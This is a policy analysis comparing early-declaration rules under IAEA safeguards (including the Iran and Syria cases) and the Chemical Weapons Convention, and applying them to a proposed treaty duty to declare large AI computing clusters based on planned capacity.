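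Iran said it decided to build Fordow in the second half of 2007, which suited it because it had by then withdrawn from the modified code. The IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site in earlier years, including 2006, when even Iran accepted that the modified code applied. The breach depended on when Iran had made the decision, but nobody outside Iran could prove that date or what the early digging was for.

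The legal position was also less clear than Iran's critics at the IAEA suggested. In March 2009, the agency's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with its subsidiary arrangements, but that it was difficult to conclude that this alone breached the safeguards agreement. The reporting trigger was in a subsidiary document, which had made it easier to update in 1992 but also made a violation easier to play down.

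Iran returned to the modified code in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA), which limited its programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran stopped applying the code on 23 February 2021, the second time it had done so.

Iran now bases its case on the JCPOA. It treats the modified Code 3.1 as one of the voluntary transparency measures listed in the deal, and argues that the deal allowed it to stop performing its commitments once the other side had broken theirs. On this view, only the original Code 3.1 currently binds Iran. In letters of November 2023 and February 2024, Iran promised to supply design information for new plants "in due time".

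The IAEA replied in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) that Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, 12 years before the JCPOA existed. Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only if both sides agree, and the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending them. In the IAEA's view, the JCPOA has no legal effect on any of this. The Board took the same position in June 2024, when it called the modified code "a legal obligation for Iran" (IAEA, 2025).

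The IAEA has the stronger argument, because Iran has not identified any clause in the safeguards agreement that lets it suspend the modified code on its own. Iran can fairly point out that the 2015 deal included the code, and that governments seldom bargain for something they are already owed. But promising to resume a duty does not make the duty optional. Even so, the IAEA still does not have the design information.

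### The reactor near Darkhovin

Iran has long planned to build a power reactor, the IR-360, near Darkhovin in the country's south-west. It would produce 360 megawatts, according to FDD (2024), a Washington policy institute that urged the IAEA's Board to censure Iran over the case. In November 2023 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, announced that excavation for the main building would begin within days. The IAEA saw the digging on commercial satellite images in early December.

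On 5 February 2024, the IAEA asked Iran for updated design information on the IR-360. It also asked for preliminary information on Iran Hormoz, another planned plant, where satellite images showed that work had begun. Iran refused both requests two days later, saying that the modified code was suspended. The IAEA answered on 20 February with its argument about Article 39, and Iran did not change its position.

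Eslami had announced this reactor himself, and anyone with access to satellite images could follow the work. But the IAEA lost the chance to examine the design and to plan visits while the foundations were open. Satellites can therefore replace the part of an early declaration that shows construction is under way, but not the part that describes what the finished plant will be able to do.

By June 2026, an IAEA report listed a Karun nuclear power plant at Darkhovin among Iran's declared facilities. In the same report, the IAEA still referred to the IR-360 when describing the new reactors for which it had received no early design information.

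### A change to the pipework at Fordow

Iran has also disagreed with the IAEA about changes to a declared plant. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges that were making highly enriched uranium. The IAEA told its members that this was a "substantial change in the design information" and that Iran should have reported it in advance, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. Iran's nuclear chief called the report incorrect.

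Iran had changed how the machines were connected, but not the machines themselves or the building. The new connections affected what the plant could produce and made the IAEA's monitoring plan out of date. Inspectors noticed because they already visited Fordow often and knew the declared arrangement. Noticing would have been much harder at a plant for which they had no design information. The IAEA responded by visiting more often, which gave it a better chance of catching the next change but did not restore advance notice.

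### Syria's building at Dair Alzour

Syria never declared the building that Israel bombed at Dair Alzour on 6 September 2007. The United States gave the IAEA its intelligence on the site in April 2008, and Syria allowed inspectors one visit that June. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. Syria maintained that the destroyed building had been a non-nuclear military site.

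In May 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not be certain, because the evidence that a visit during construction would have provided no longer existed. US officials believed that the reactor had been close to completion but had not received fuel, so Syria could have argued under the original code that its declaration was only just falling due. The declaration was years late under the modified code, which made it much easier for the IAEA to call the failure to declare a breach.

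In June 2011, the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China had voted against the Board's resolution, and the Council took no action. The requirement to declare a plant early let the IAEA establish a clear violation, but only three years and nine months after the plant was destroyed. The requirement gave no warning, because Syria ignored it and foreign intelligence found the building.

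### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Eslami said the site was already built and enrichment would start once workers had installed the centrifuges. If the first uranium was not due to arrive for at least 180 days, Iran could claim that it had met the original deadline, but the modified code would have required notice before construction began.

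The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The inspectors cancelled their visit and had left the country by the end of the month. If Iran had given notice when it decided to build, the inspectors would probably have been familiar with the site for years by then, and would at least have had its location and a set of drawings.

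In February 2026, the IAEA again asked Iran for a design examination and a visit. It offered to carry out the examination at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation if the site was inaccessible. Iran answered that the plant had come under illegal military attack. The IAEA could not confirm this because it did not know where the plant was. At the end of February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

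By November, seventeen months after the declaration, Iran had still given the IAEA only the plant's name and city. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but that a senior diplomat said its location and status remained unknown. The IAEA told its members that it did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material.

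Iran blames the attacks for the interruption. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued in November that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet PressTV. The IAEA calls the situation unprecedented. The bombing explains why the visit of 13 June did not take place, but not why Iran has withheld drawings that inspectors could read in an office in Tehran. Iran may fear that a precise location would help its enemies choose targets. A state under threat of attack might have the same fear about declaring a valuable AI site, and a duty to declare early would expose the site for longer.

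### What follows a breach

In most of the world, governments routinely follow Modified Code 3.1 and report new plants when they decide to build them. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply Modified Code 3.1. Such wide compliance is good evidence that early notice is practical for a large industry with commercial secrets. It is weaker evidence that early notice restrains a state determined to hide something, since governments with nothing to hide lose little by complying.

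The IAEA cannot punish a state that refuses to cooperate. Its Board can find a violation and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. In June 2026, the Board demanded access to Iran's sites but did not refer Iran to the Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September, it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to make the referral. Russia and China opposed the referral and joined Iran in stating that it had no legal basis, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

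After an earlier referral by the Board, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran responded to the sanctions by dropping the modified code, which requires early notice of new plants. It restored the code when the 2015 deal promised sanctions relief, and dropped it again after the United States withdrew from the deal. Iran could therefore bargain with early notice. An AI treaty would run the same risk if the rule for when to declare a cluster were in a side document that a government could suspend without leaving the treaty.

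Enforcement was also slow. Almost 15 months passed between Iran's declaration of the Isfahan plant and the September 2026 referral. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 took about 16 months to go from the first land clearing to nearly 1 GW.

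## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention require of new plants?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets industry make many of the substances that could go into them, so states must declare some ordinary factories. The modified nuclear code normally requires notice of a new plant as soon as a state decides to build it, but under the Convention the timing depends on how dangerous the product is. A state must give six months' notice before opening a laboratory that will make nerve agent, while a large plant making common organic chemicals can run for more than a year before the state has to declare it.

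States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which also employs the inspectors. The deadlines are in the Verification Annex, which is part of the treaty (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*), so a member could not argue, as Iran did over Code 3.1, that its parliament had never ratified them.

### Four classes of plant

The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses and include warfare agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of their closest ingredients. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses but could also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene and triethanolamine, in large quantities. The treaty also has a category for plants that make organic chemicals not on any schedule, called "other chemical production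 facilities".

| Class | What makes a plant declarable | Notice period | Verification Annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A plan to operate it | 180 days before operations begin, or before a planned change | Part VI, paragraphs 13, 14, 17 and 18 |
| Schedule 2 | Output or use above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne (depending on the chemical) in any of the past three years, or expected next year | 60 days before the calendar year begins; 5 days before an activity added later | Part VII, paragraphs 3 and 4 |
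| Schedule 3 | Output above 30 tonnes of one chemical last year, or expected next year | Same as Schedule 2 | Part VIII, paragraphs 3 and 4 |
| Other | Output last year above 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals, or above 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | None; the state updates its list within 90 days of the new year | Part IX, paragraphs 1 and 3 |

### Six months' notice for the most dangerous chemicals

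A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and may never hold more than one tonne in total. Most production must take place at a single small facility, whose reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each. A few other facilities may make up to 10 kg a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to be declared.

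At least 180 days before a new single small-scale facility begins operating, the state must provide its precise location, a detailed technical description, diagrams and an inventory of equipment. A state could therefore finish the building before declaring it, as under the original Code 3.1.

This matters less for a plant with 100-litre vessels than for an enrichment plant. The treaty also bars a new facility from operating until the state and the OPCW have concluded an agreement on how inspectors will work there (Part VI, paragraphs 26 and 32). If the negotiations take eight months, the facility has to wait eight months, even if the state gave its 180 days' notice on time.

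The state must also give 180 days' notice of planned changes to the facility. The first declaration includes an equipment inventory and diagrams, so a change to either can require an amendment. The state submits a forecast 90 days before each year begins and a report within 90 days after it ends, and both must mention changes to the facility. A change that the state failed to announce should therefore appear in the next annual report.

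Governments need their own rules to meet these deadlines, because companies run many of the facilities. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *New Schedule 1 production facility* (2006) requires 200 days' notice from any company that intends to make more than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The company declares the facility to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The extra 20 days presumably give officials time to check the declaration and forward it to The Hague. If the bureau does not object within 30 days, the facility counts as approved, and it is subject to a first inspection within 200 days of the declaration. An AI treaty would need a similar margin, because a cluster's owner would report to its government, which would then report internationally.

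In 2019 member states added chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time, including the Novichok nerve agents. The change took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after notification. By then, some facilities might already have been working with the new chemicals, and their governments could no longer give advance notice. The treaty had no rule for this, so the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) supplied one. Facilities already doing such work could continue if their governments declared it by 2 October 2020. A government planning a new facility for such work had to give 180 days' notice. For work planned at a facility it had already declared, it had to give that notice only if the work required changes to the details in the original declaration. An AI treaty would need a similar transitional rule whenever its parties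 lowered the threshold, because some clusters above the new threshold would already be running.

### Plans for the coming year

For Schedule 2 and 3 plants, the state reports once a year what it expects each site to do in the next calendar year. Plans for 2026 were due on 1 November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). If the owner later adds an activity to the plan, the state must declare it at least five days before it begins.

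The required notice varies widely. A plant due to start on 1 January 2026 needed 61 days' notice, and one already scheduled for December 2026 needed 13 months. If an owner decided in February to start production in March, five days were enough. The period depends on when the owner decided, which outsiders can seldom prove, as the dispute over Fordow showed. A company that wants to avoid attention can delay its formal decision until after the November deadline.

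The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, revised in 2022, sets out which later changes need the five-day notice. They include starting production at an undeclared plant and adding another listed chemical. For Schedule 2, they also include any increase in the expected quantity and any work outside the three-month window the state declared. For Schedule 3, an increase needs this notice only if it moves the plant into a higher band, for example from 30–200 tonnes to 200–1,000 tonnes. Reductions in quantity do not need it. The wide bands spare operators from reporting every small revision, but they also let a plant more than quadruple its output, from 210 to 990 tonnes, without a new declaration.

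None of these deadlines depends on construction. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) points out that states do not have to supply design information for Schedule 2 plants. If a new Schedule 2 site is large enough for routine inspection, its first inspection is due within a year after the state first declares production. Inspectors may therefore first see the plant after it has been running for months.

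### Plants that states list afterwards

States report other chemical production facilities based only on the previous year's output. Suppose a plant opens on 1 December 2025 and makes 150 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals a month. It makes only 150 tonnes in 2025, below the 200-tonne threshold. It passes the threshold in January 2026, but the state does not have to list it until the end of March 2027, 16 months after it opened.

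The delay does little harm for most of these plants, since they make ordinary industrial products. The drafters set a lower threshold of 30 tonnes for plants that work with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because many nerve and blister agents contain these elements. But even these plants do not have to give advance notice.

A similar rule for AI, based on a site's computing work in the previous year, would be useless as a warning, because in 16 months xAI could have built the first Colossus cluster, doubled it and enlarged it again.

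### Output that rises and falls

The look-back period determines how long a plant must still be declared after its production drops. It is three calendar years for Schedule 2 and one for Schedule 3. The table follows one plant in each schedule. Each exceeds its threshold in 2022, stays below it in 2023 and 2024, and exceeds it again in 2025.

| Report on past activities due in March | Schedule 2 plant | Schedule 3 plant |
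|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Declared | Declared |
| 2024 | Declared, because of 2022 | Not declared |
| 2025 | Declared, because of 2022 | Not declared |
| 2026 | Declared | Declared |

The Schedule 2 plant stays in the declarations throughout, although it exceeded its threshold in only two of the four years. To have it removed, the owner would have to keep production below the threshold for three full years. The Schedule 3 plant drops out after one year below its threshold and reappears when the state declares its plans for 2025. A longer look-back period suits chemicals that are useful to a weapons maker in small amounts, because the equipment and skilled staff probably remain in place during a pause. It also means more paperwork for sites that have stopped production permanently.

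When a plant disappears from a state's declarations, the OPCW cannot tell whether production fell or the government forgot to report. The OPCW handbook encourages states to send a notice when a site stops, but this is voluntary. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) records that eight governments declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024, so in 2025 the OPCW had to ask them whether those activities were still declarable. If a treaty required a statement when a site fell below the threshold, inspectors would know that a government that sent nothing was in breach.

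### How the treaty defines capacity

The thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 depend on how much a plant makes or uses, not on how much it could make. The treaty still needs a definition of capacity, because states must report it for each Schedule 2 production plant and inspectors consider it when deciding how often to return.

Article II, paragraph 10, defines production capacity as the yearly quantity of a specific chemical that a plant could make, so a plant that can make five chemicals has five capacities. The figure is based on the process in use or, if the plant is not yet running, on the process planned for it, so an unfinished plant can have a capacity.

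The paragraph then gives two ways to find the number. The preferred one is the "nameplate capacity", which is the output shown in one or more test runs under conditions that maximise quantity. Engineers often use this term for a manufacturer's rating instead. If no test-run figure exists, the state uses the "design capacity", the corresponding output calculated from theory.

Suppose engineers calculate that a new plant can make 12 tonnes a year. Its capacity is 12 tonnes until a proper test run replaces that figure, so the owner cannot get a capacity of zero by declining to test. If a test shows a rate of 9 tonnes a year, the capacity becomes 9 tonnes. A deliberately slow run should not count, because the conditions have to be set for maximum output. However, the operator conducts the test, and an inspector would need some knowledge of the process to recognise that a run was deliberately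 slow.

For an AI cluster, the tested figure corresponds to the measured peak and the calculated figure to the theoretical peak of its chips. Applying the Convention's rule, which uses the calculated figure only when there is no tested one, would give a cluster a capacity before its first benchmark. It would also give the owner a reason to run the benchmark poorly. A treaty could remove that incentive by always using the higher of the two figures.

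### Factories designed for weapons

The treaty has a much stricter test for chemical weapons production facilities. Article II, paragraph 8, covers any equipment "designed, constructed or used" since 1 January 1946 to fill chemical weapons or to carry out the last stage of making certain chemicals, along with the buildings that house it. Those chemicals are the ones listed in Schedule 1 and any others that could serve as weapons and have almost no legitimate use.

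A facility qualifies if it was designed, constructed or used to produce chemical weapons, so a factory that never ran can qualify, and equipment can qualify by its design alone. The definition refers to what the equipment would contain "when the equipment is in operation", so inspectors do not have to find a trace of the chemical. A state had to declare such facilities within 30 days of joining and then close and destroy them, except for some that it could convert to peaceful use. The treaty sets no notice period for new ones because it bans them.

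Even this definition leaves out facilities able to make less than one tonne a year, as paragraph 10 defines capacity. It also exempts the permitted small-scale facility and some plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product. The drafters therefore used both purpose and capacity to define weapons plants, but relied on output for most civilian plants.

A test based on purpose works best when inspectors can tell what equipment is for by looking at it, as with a line that fills artillery shells with liquid agent. An AI cluster built to train a prohibited model would look much like one built to run a chatbot, so inspectors would have to search company records for evidence of its purpose, which would be harder to establish than its capacity.

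### Multi-purpose plants

Many chemical companies own plants that can make different products on the same equipment. A plant might make a Schedule 2 chemical in spring, a Schedule 3 chemical in summer and unscheduled products for the rest of the year. The OPCW handbook calls this a mixed plant and requires the state to declare it under every part of the annex that applies. A plant that exceeded the thresholds for all three categories would be declared three times, each time with different details and a different look-back period. If it made only unscheduled products the following year, it would drop out of the next Schedule 3 report but remain in the Schedule 2 declarations for two more years.

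For a Schedule 2 plant, the state must also specify whether the equipment is dedicated to the declared activity or multi-purpose. This is useful because a plant that can switch between legal products may also be able to switch to an illegal one with little more than different ingredients and instructions. A dedicated plant might first need new pipes or vessels, which would take time and leave evidence.

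Inspectors assess this risk during their first visit. The criteria in Part VII, paragraph 18, include the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities in storage, the plant's production capacity and its "capability and convertibility" for making, storing and filling toxic chemicals. The result affects how closely inspectors look and how often they return, up to a limit of two routine inspections a year.

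How easily a plant could be converted affects only inspections, not whether the plant must be declared. Routine inspections begin only when the site exceeds a second, higher threshold. For the least tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals, a site must be declared above 1 tonne a year but is open to routine inspection only above 10 tonnes. A very adaptable plant that makes 5 tonnes a year would be declared to the OPCW but would not receive routine Schedule 2 inspections.

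AI clusters are multi-purpose from the start, since an owner can switch many of the same chips from serving customers to training a model by loading different software. Convertibility would therefore be a poor way to rank clusters with similar chips and interconnects, but it would be more useful for distinguishing those clusters from halls where the network is too slow for the chips to work together on one large task.

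### Capable plants that stand idle

Output thresholds miss plants with large unused capacity. Suppose a company completes a plant that could make 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, then loses its customer and never starts production. The plant made nothing last year and its owner expects to make nothing next year, so the state does not have to declare it under the rules for civilian industry. Similarly, if a Schedule 2 chemical has a 1-tonne threshold, a plant with a capacity of 100 tonnes can make 900 kg of it every year without being declarable for it. A government that wanted a reserve of weapons capacity could keep such plants ready.

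The treaty partly addresses this problem. If somebody designed or built the idle plant to make weapons, the stricter definition applies and the state is in breach, whatever the plant has produced. Other members can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice of the location. But a government needs some reason to suspect a particular site first, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A declaration would have told inspectors that the plant existed before anyone suspected it.

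Output thresholds are also more practical, because companies already record what they make and an inspector can compare a declaration with invoices and stock records. Capacity is harder to establish because the treaty defines it separately for each chemical. Under a capacity threshold, the owner of a flexible plant might have to calculate a figure for every listed chemical the equipment could make, including many the owner had never considered making. The declarations would be longer and probably less reliable. This is a good argument for output thresholds in the chemical industry, and it explains why the gap exists, but it does not close the gap.

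The reasons for accepting output thresholds in the chemical treaty are weaker for AI, and they do not justify waiting until a cluster has done a certain amount of work before requiring its declaration. A cluster's installed capacity is a single number that does not change with the software. There are also fewer sites, at least with a high threshold. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. An idle cluster may also be quicker to put to use than an idle chemical plant, which needs ingredients and often cleaning and repairs.

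### Late and missing declarations

The OPCW's published figures on whether governments meet their deadlines show that most members follow the system, but a steady number of reports are late.

| Declaration | States with something to declare | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Past activities, 2019 | 85 | 57 (67%) |
| Past activities, 2024 | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Schedule 1 plans for 2026 | 24 | 21 (88%) |
| Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 | 37 | 35 (95%) |

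The figures for 2019 come from the OPCW (2021), and those declarations were due in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The others come from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The status report of June 2025 gave a higher rate for 2024, 83%, because only 83 states had reported by then. The other seven reported later, which lowered the rate. Early figures like this tend to look too good because they leave out the governments that are most overdue.

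Governments were more punctual with plans than with reports on the past. The on-time rate for 2025 plans was also 95% (OPCW, 2025). This is encouraging for a treaty that depends on advance notice, but the two kinds of declaration come from different groups of states. The states that file plans have plants handling scheduled chemicals, and most have large chemical industries and experienced officials. Many of the others only have to report trade or unscheduled production. The OPCW's status report also counts a state as on time if at least part of its declaration arrives by the deadline, and it does not measure whether the contents are correct.

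Most delays are short. Of the 14 late reports for 2024 that had arrived by the end of May 2025, ten were no more than 30 days overdue, and Belgium's came one day late. But Serbia did not report on its Schedule 1 facility until 22 July, almost four months late, and Kuwait's report arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

Compliance seems to be worst with the five-day notices. This rule has the shortest notice period, and it depends on a company telling its government about a change of plan, and the government telling the OPCW, within days. According to the OPCW handbook, states fail to declare many of these additional activities on time, and the OPCW often learns of them only from the next annual report or during an inspection. The handbook gives no numbers, but the OPCW has little reason to exaggerate a failure in its own system. Some Schedule 2 and 3 sites also operate for several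 years before their governments identify and declare them.

The penalties are mild. According to the OPCW guidance, if inspectors find that a state did not report past Schedule 1 activities or a change to a facility, they record an issue requiring further attention and ask for a correction. If an activity is missing from a forecast, they only note it in the inspection report's section for further information. If a state leaves a possible error unexplained for 90 days and the OPCW cannot tell whether the site is open to inspection, the OPCW informs its Executive Council.

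This patience is reasonable when a declaration is late because a ministry is understaffed, which is probably the reason in most cases. But Tanzman and Kellman warned in 2000 that if many governments declare late or inaccurately, evidence of serious violations could be "lost in the noise". A state that is hiding something can then miss a deadline without standing out. In 2024, it would have been one of 21 states that reported late.

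## Should planned capacity make a site declarable?

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare some plants based on what their owners expect to produce next year. An AI treaty could make a site declarable based on capacity planned further ahead, counting every approved phase. But developers apply for electricity at many more sites than they build, so the duty to declare a site should start when its owner takes on an obligation that is expensive to abandon, such as a signed electricity contract.

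### Documents that prove a plan

Inspectors cannot check an intention, so the treaty would have to name the documents that count as a plan.

| Document | What inspectors can learn from it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Date of the decision, budget, number of phases | The company writes it, keeps it and chooses its date |
| Building permit | Floor area, generators and cooling, with a date set by an outside authority | Contains little about chips |
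| Electricity contract | Megawatts, delivery dates and the money at stake | The load may not be for AI, and an owner with its own generators may not need one |
| Chip order | Type and number of chips | May come late, and one order can supply several sites |

When one company puts up the buildings and another owns the chips, as at Abilene, each may hold some of these documents. A treaty would have to place the duty on the state, which could then collect the documents from each company.

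The word "approved" needs a definition too. Suppose an owner has an electricity contract for eight buildings but building permits for only two. If only the permitted buildings counted, the owner could keep the site below the threshold for years by applying for one permit at a time. A safer rule would count the largest total that any binding document covers. Spare land would not count until the owner had committed to using it.

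### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

A chip order gives the capacity directly. An electricity contract gives only megawatts, which inspectors would have to convert:

planned capacity = (power for computing ÷ power per chip) × H100-equivalents per chip

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the server and network equipment. The power for computing is the contracted load minus the power for cooling and lighting, which is 20 to 50% of the power for computing.

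A site with a contract for 120 MW has 100 MW for computing if cooling and lighting add 20% to the computing load. Epoch AI's figures for the first Colossus cluster, 139 MW for 100,000 H100s, give 1.39 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100 MW would power about 72,000 H100s, well below a threshold of 101,000.

The site can exceed the threshold under the same contract if the owner buys newer chips. At Abilene, about 50,000 Blackwell chips use 103 MW, or 2.06 kilowatts each. At that rate, the contracted power could run about 48,500 Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s. The table repeats the calculation for three generations of chips, using densities derived from Epoch's figures.

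| Chips assumed | H100-equivalents per kilowatt | If cooling and lighting add 20% | If they add 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, as at the first Colossus | 0.72 | 72,000 | 58,000 |
| Blackwell, as at Abilene | 1.23 | 123,000 | 98,000 |
| Chips expected at Hyperion | 2.5 | 250,000 | 200,000 |

The choice of chip matters more than the cooling, though with Blackwell chips the cooling alone decides whether the site is declarable. A fixed limit in megawatts would also go out of date quickly, because the 101,000 threshold corresponds to 140 MW of electricity for computing with H100s, 82 MW with Blackwell chips and 40 MW with the chips expected at Hyperion.

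A treaty could avoid arguments over each site by assuming that every site will use the densest chip on sale when its owner signs the contract. An owner who planned to use older chips or run ordinary servers could produce purchase orders to prove it.

Planned power capacity can't be used to enforce a very low threshold. Sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, too little for a utility to notice. An electricity contract also doesn't show how much memory the chips have. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as the older A100, can hold large models while staying under a limit on speed alone. It recommends covering any cluster with more memory or more speed than 16 H100s. Inspectors could apply that rule using a chip order, but not using a grid contract.

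### What early notice gains

Early notice would let inspectors visit before builders cover the foundations and trenches. At an AI site, the trenches may hold ducts for optical fibre between buildings, and these ducts affect whether separate halls can later work as one cluster.

Counting planned capacity would also stop an owner from avoiding notice by opening in small phases. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, for example, sets out an application process for new data centres and expansions of 25 MW or more. If a treaty copied that wording, an owner could add 24 MW at a time without declaring anything. With Blackwell chips and 20% for cooling and lighting, each addition would hold almost 25,000 H100-equivalents, and the fifth would take the site past 101,000. A rule based on the planned total would require the owner to declare before the first addition if it had already committed to all five,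 and otherwise no later than when it committed to the fifth.

Declaring planned capacity could give other states years of warning. By February 2026, AEP Ohio had signed contracts, under its new rules, for data centres due to enter service by 2030, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. A quick conversion like the first Colossus would give much less warning.

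### Requests that lead to nothing

The most serious practical objection is that a register of plans would fill up with speculative projects. By the summer of 2026, Texas had 474 GW of requests for grid connections, up from 48 GW in 2023 and more than five times the state's record peak demand (Stanciuc 2026, *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*). Some of the requests may come from heavy users of electricity other than data centres. But if all of them counted as planned capacity, Texas alone would have to declare about 490 million H100-equivalents, assuming Blackwell chips and 20% for cooling and lighting. That is more than 400 times Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 in June 2026.

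Most of these developers are not lying. Stanciuc explains that a developer can apply at several sites for little money and build at only one. Waiting is risky because a rival with an earlier application may get the connection first. Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026) compares the requests across the middle of the United States to the electricity used by every home in the country, and warns that much of the demand may be an illusion.

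The Texas authorities could not tell which projects were real either, and a foreign inspectorate would have even less chance of doing so. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections to the state's main grid (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). He also ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

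In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, to create special terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). Developers then had to commit money to keep their place in the queue, first by paying for a study of their project and later by signing a long contract.

| Stage | Data-centre load in AEP Ohio's area |
|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | 30 to 38 GW, depending on the date and source |
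| Projects that had paid for a study, September 2025 | 13.0 GW |
| Contracts signed under the new terms, February 2026 | 5.6 GW |

Between 15 and 19% of the requested capacity ended in a signed contract. The small study fee removed many projects, but paying it was, alone, weak evidence that a developer would sign. AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, counted 11.1 GW from the projects that had paid, after a 15% reduction to reflect the minimum payment in the new contracts. Five months later, developers had signed for about half of that.

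Some of the missing projects may have been real but moved to other states because of the new terms, a risk that the Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio’s Competitive Edge* (2026) warns about. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association contends that AEP inflated its figures from the beginning, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Either way, an application for power is poor evidence that anybody will build a cluster.

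Stanciuc reports that when Exelon, another US utility company, required more collateral from developers, 40% of the demand disappeared. Exelon had already classed those projects as highly probable, so a utility's own judgment of which plans are serious would not be a safe trigger for declaration either.

Even signed contracts overstate how much capacity will soon be running. AEP Ohio has nearly 18 GW under contract for data centres, including agreements from before the new terms. The Buckeye Institute puts current data-centre demand in Ohio at about 600 MW and expects at most 3.7 GW by 2030. The AEP Ohio and Buckeye figures may cover different areas and years, but the gap between them is large. A register based on contracts would still contain many sites that open late or never reach full size.

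### Secrecy, changing plans and proof

A company that reveals where it plans to build may have to pay more for land, and its rivals learn how much capacity it will have and when. The US Commerce Department called such information "extremely sensitive" when it proposed collecting it. Governments would still fear exposing strategic sites to possible enemies.

Plans also change for reasons outside the owner's control, as the cancelled and enlarged phases at Abilene and Hyperion show. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment now threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies. Political decisions can delay many sites at once. Patel reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated the Texas audit could hold up as much as 49.8 GW. If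 states had declared those sites based on their expected opening dates, many entries would have become wrong within a day.

Proof is a harder problem, because a government that wants to hide a site can also hide the plan for it. Outsiders may never establish when it made the decision, as happened with Iran's Fordow plant. Contracts are better evidence than board minutes because the other party has a copy, but where the state owns the utility, the builder and the data centre, it controls every copy. A planned-capacity rule would therefore work best on private companies that have to deal with outside suppliers. For a secret state project, the rule would mainly help establish a violation after someone else had found the site.

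### Rules that already look ahead

The closest precedent for declaring planned clusters is a US proposal of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have filed quarterly reports covering the next six months, due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The Commerce Department would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days.

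Quarterly deadlines could have given little notice of fast projects. If the rule had been in force in 2024 and xAI had settled its plan for the first Colossus just after the April deadline, its first report would have been due on 15 July, 49 days before the cluster opened.

The proposal was also unclear about what had to happen within six months. It covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. If developing a cluster includes preparing the land, the report on Abilene's first building would have been due up to six months before land clearing began in May 2024. If the six months run to the finished cluster, the report could have waited until about March 2025. These readings differ by up to 16 months, and the department's definitions did not settle which was correct. The topics the department listed for its follow-up questions all concerned AI models, although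 the executive order behind the proposal called for the location and total computing power of clusters.

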